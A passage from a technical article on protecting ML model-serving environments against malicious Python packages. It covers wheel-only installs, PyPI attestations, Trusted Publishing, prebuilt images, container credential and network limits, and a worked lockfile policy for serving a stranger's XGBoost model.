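The waiting period also doesn't protect every installation. Astral notes that it doesn't apply to packages from Git. uv treats files without an upload time as unavailable, and PyTorch's own index doesn't publish upload times, so anyone who needs that index has to turn off the wait there. MLflow installs the pip version recorded with the model, and if that version predates the waiting-period option, it ignores a wait that the operator has set through an environment variable.

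### Refusing source distributions

pip's `--only-binary :all:` option installs only wheels, which are already built, so no package's build code can run. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* reports 219 new malicious packages, found over three months and confirmed by PyPI's administrators. Of these, 94.4% attacked during installation and 4.2% when a program imported them. Installing only wheels should therefore stop many of the disposable packages that attackers publish under misleading names.

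It does much less against hijacked releases such as Agent Framework's, whose wheels contained startup hooks. Attackers who publish disposable packages could easily switch to wheels too.

This option also helps when creating a lockfile, because uv might otherwise build a source package just to learn its dependencies. If a package has no wheel, a developer can list its dependencies in uv's `dependency-metadata` setting. Someone still has to build the wheel eventually, preferably on a machine with no credentials.

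### What an attestation shows

A PyPI attestation is a signed statement that links a package file to the build process that published it. Attestations help reveal files uploaded another way. The March LiteLLM attack was a direct upload of this kind, and *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* treats it as a mismatch between the public source code and the package people received. If a project's releases normally have attestations, a new release without them is suspicious.

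The check helps only if someone makes it before installation, and pip doesn't by default. Many packages have no attestations to check.

Attestations also don't show whether the build process was safe. Ultralytics 8.3.41 came from the project's own release process, so an attestation for it would have correctly named the repository and workflow. In October 2026, the LiteLLM attacker used the company's release process with stolen approvals, so an attestation could also have looked normal.

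PyPI's Trusted Publishing gives an approved build process a short-lived token when it publishes, so maintainers needn't store a permanent one. According to the summit recap, adoption has risen from about 10% to 30%. With Trusted Publishing, LiteLLM would have had no permanent token for an attacker to steal through Trivy in March. LinuxBot, in *PyPI now rejects new files after 14 days*, attributes that attack to a "mutable reference", a label that Trivy's attacker could point at different code. Even with Trusted Publishing, such code could still have published a release if it ran inside an approved build process.

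### Building the environment before deployment

An operator can install a model's packages once into an image, have the image reviewed, and run every server from it. The servers then need no access to a package index, and the reviewer examines the files that will run, not just a list of package names.

The examination should include startup hooks. The reviewer can search the image's `site-packages` for `.pth` files, `sitecustomize.py` and `usercustomize.py`, but should do this from another machine or container, since starting the image's own Python would run the hooks. Some results will be harmless, such as the `.pth` file that setuptools installs.

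Databricks offers a version of this approach for MLflow models. According to its *Serverless optimized deployments for model serving endpoints*, when a developer passes `env_pack` while registering a model, Databricks packs the model and the notebook's environment then instead of building a container at deployment. The server gets the environment the developer used, which was the feature's main purpose along with speed. The feature works only for custom models served without a GPU, and the environment can't exceed 1 GB.

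By default, `env_pack` also installs the model's dependencies in the developer's notebook to check that they work. For a stranger's model, this moves the risk from the server to a notebook that may have access to the company's data. Setting `install_dependencies=False` skips that step.

Seldon's developers recommend prebuilt environments because building the conda environment at startup can take so long that Kubernetes treats the server as failed. Seldon's *MLFlow Server* suggests that teams with a stable environment build their own server image with fixed dependencies and reuse it for later versions of the model. That image then needs only one security review.

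A finished image can contain malware, as LiteLLM's Docker images did, and every server started from it will contain that malware too. Operators should refer to an image by its digest instead of a tag, which can be moved to a different image. They also have to rebuild the image to get security fixes, and a team that finds this tedious may leave known flaws in place for months.

### Limiting what the installed code can reach

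Packages in a separate Python environment still run under the same account as other programs, so the environment isn't a security boundary. A container can keep packages away from most of the host's files, but PyTorch warns in TorchServe's security policy that running an untrusted model archive in one "does not guarantee isolation from a security perspective". Containers normally share the host's operating system kernel, so a kernel flaw or a careless setting can let code out. A separate virtual machine gives stronger protection but takes more memory and administration.

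The credentials inside the container matter at least as much. Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *LiteLLM supply chain attack and securing Python dependencies* reports that when the March malware found Kubernetes credentials, it read all the cluster's secrets, then tried to start privileged containers on every machine and install permanent backdoors. Kubernetes gives containers an access token by default, but the operator can turn this off, and a server that only makes predictions rarely needs the token. The operator should also block the internal address from which cloud machines obtain credentials.

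Restricting outgoing traffic makes it hard for a malicious package to send out stolen data. Most model servers only answer requests, so they can work with all outgoing connections blocked. The block has to include DNS, because malware can hide data in DNS queries, as torchtriton did. Blocking outgoing connections won't stop malicious code from changing predictions or from putting stolen data into the server's normal answers, where an attacker who can send requests could read it.

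This approach is less useful for a LiteLLM gateway, which has to hold the keys for language model services and connect to those services. The operator can block its other connections and set a spending limit on each key, but harmful code in the gateway can still use the keys.

### A policy for serving a stranger's model

Suppose a team wants to serve an XGBoost model that a stranger has published. The folder contains the trees in XGBoost's JSON format and this requirements file:

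```
xgboost==2.1.4
pandas==2.2.3
tabular-helpers==0.3.1
```

The team first copies the trees and sets aside the stranger's environment files and wheels. It reads the package list only for clues about versions. XGBoost and pandas make sense for this model, but nothing in a file of trees requires `tabular-helpers`, so the team leaves it out. If the model needs preprocessing from that package, the team has to read the package's code or write the preprocessing itself.

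The team then writes a new `requirements.in`, adding MLflow to run the server:

```
mlflow
xgboost==2.1.4
pandas==2.2.3
```

It creates the lock in a container that has the server's operating system and Python version but no credentials:

```
uv pip compile requirements.in \
    --default-index <approved mirror> \
    --exclude-newer "1 week" \
    --only-binary :all: \
    --generate-hashes \
    -o requirements.txt
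```

This command uses one index, ignores releases from the past week, refuses source distributions and records hashes. The one-week wait works only if the mirror supplies upload times. The team checks the locked versions for known flaws before continuing.

Next, the team downloads the wheels, disconnects the build container from the network and installs them:

```
pip download -r requirements.txt -d wheels \
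    --require-hashes --only-binary :all: \
    --index-url <approved mirror>

pip install -r requirements.txt --require-hashes \
    --no-index --find-links wheels
```

The download accepts only wheels, so it runs no package code. The `--no-index` option limits the second command to the files in the `wheels` folder.

Still offline, the team loads the trees with XGBoost and saves them as a new MLflow model, which avoids running any loading code in the stranger's MLflow folder. The team then checks the image for startup hooks and compares the model's predictions with any examples the publisher provided.

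In production, the team runs the image by its digest, with `mlflow models serve --env-manager local` so that MLflow installs nothing. The server runs under an unprivileged account, and its file system is read-only except for a temporary directory. It has no cloud credentials or outgoing connections.

The policy works well here because the trees contain no code and need only well-known packages. If the stranger's model is a pickle file or comes with custom Python code, replacing the package list doesn't remove the stranger's code. The team can read the custom code and derive the list from its imports, as it could for moondream2 and `einops`, but a pickle is harder to inspect. In either case, containment provides most of the protection, and the team shouldn't load the model anywhere that has useful credentials.

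A new model may need a version of transformers released the same day, so the team has to wait a week or make an exception for one of its most important packages. Some models that run on GPUs need a package that is available only as source code, so the team has to run the package's build code somewhere.

On a hosted service such as Hugging Face's Inference Endpoints, the team can copy the model's repository and replace `requirements.txt`, or supply its own container, but the provider controls much of the network and the underlying machines. These precautions can also take a day or more for one unusual model. A team that serves dozens of models will probably need a few shared images, and will have to turn down models that don't fit any of them.
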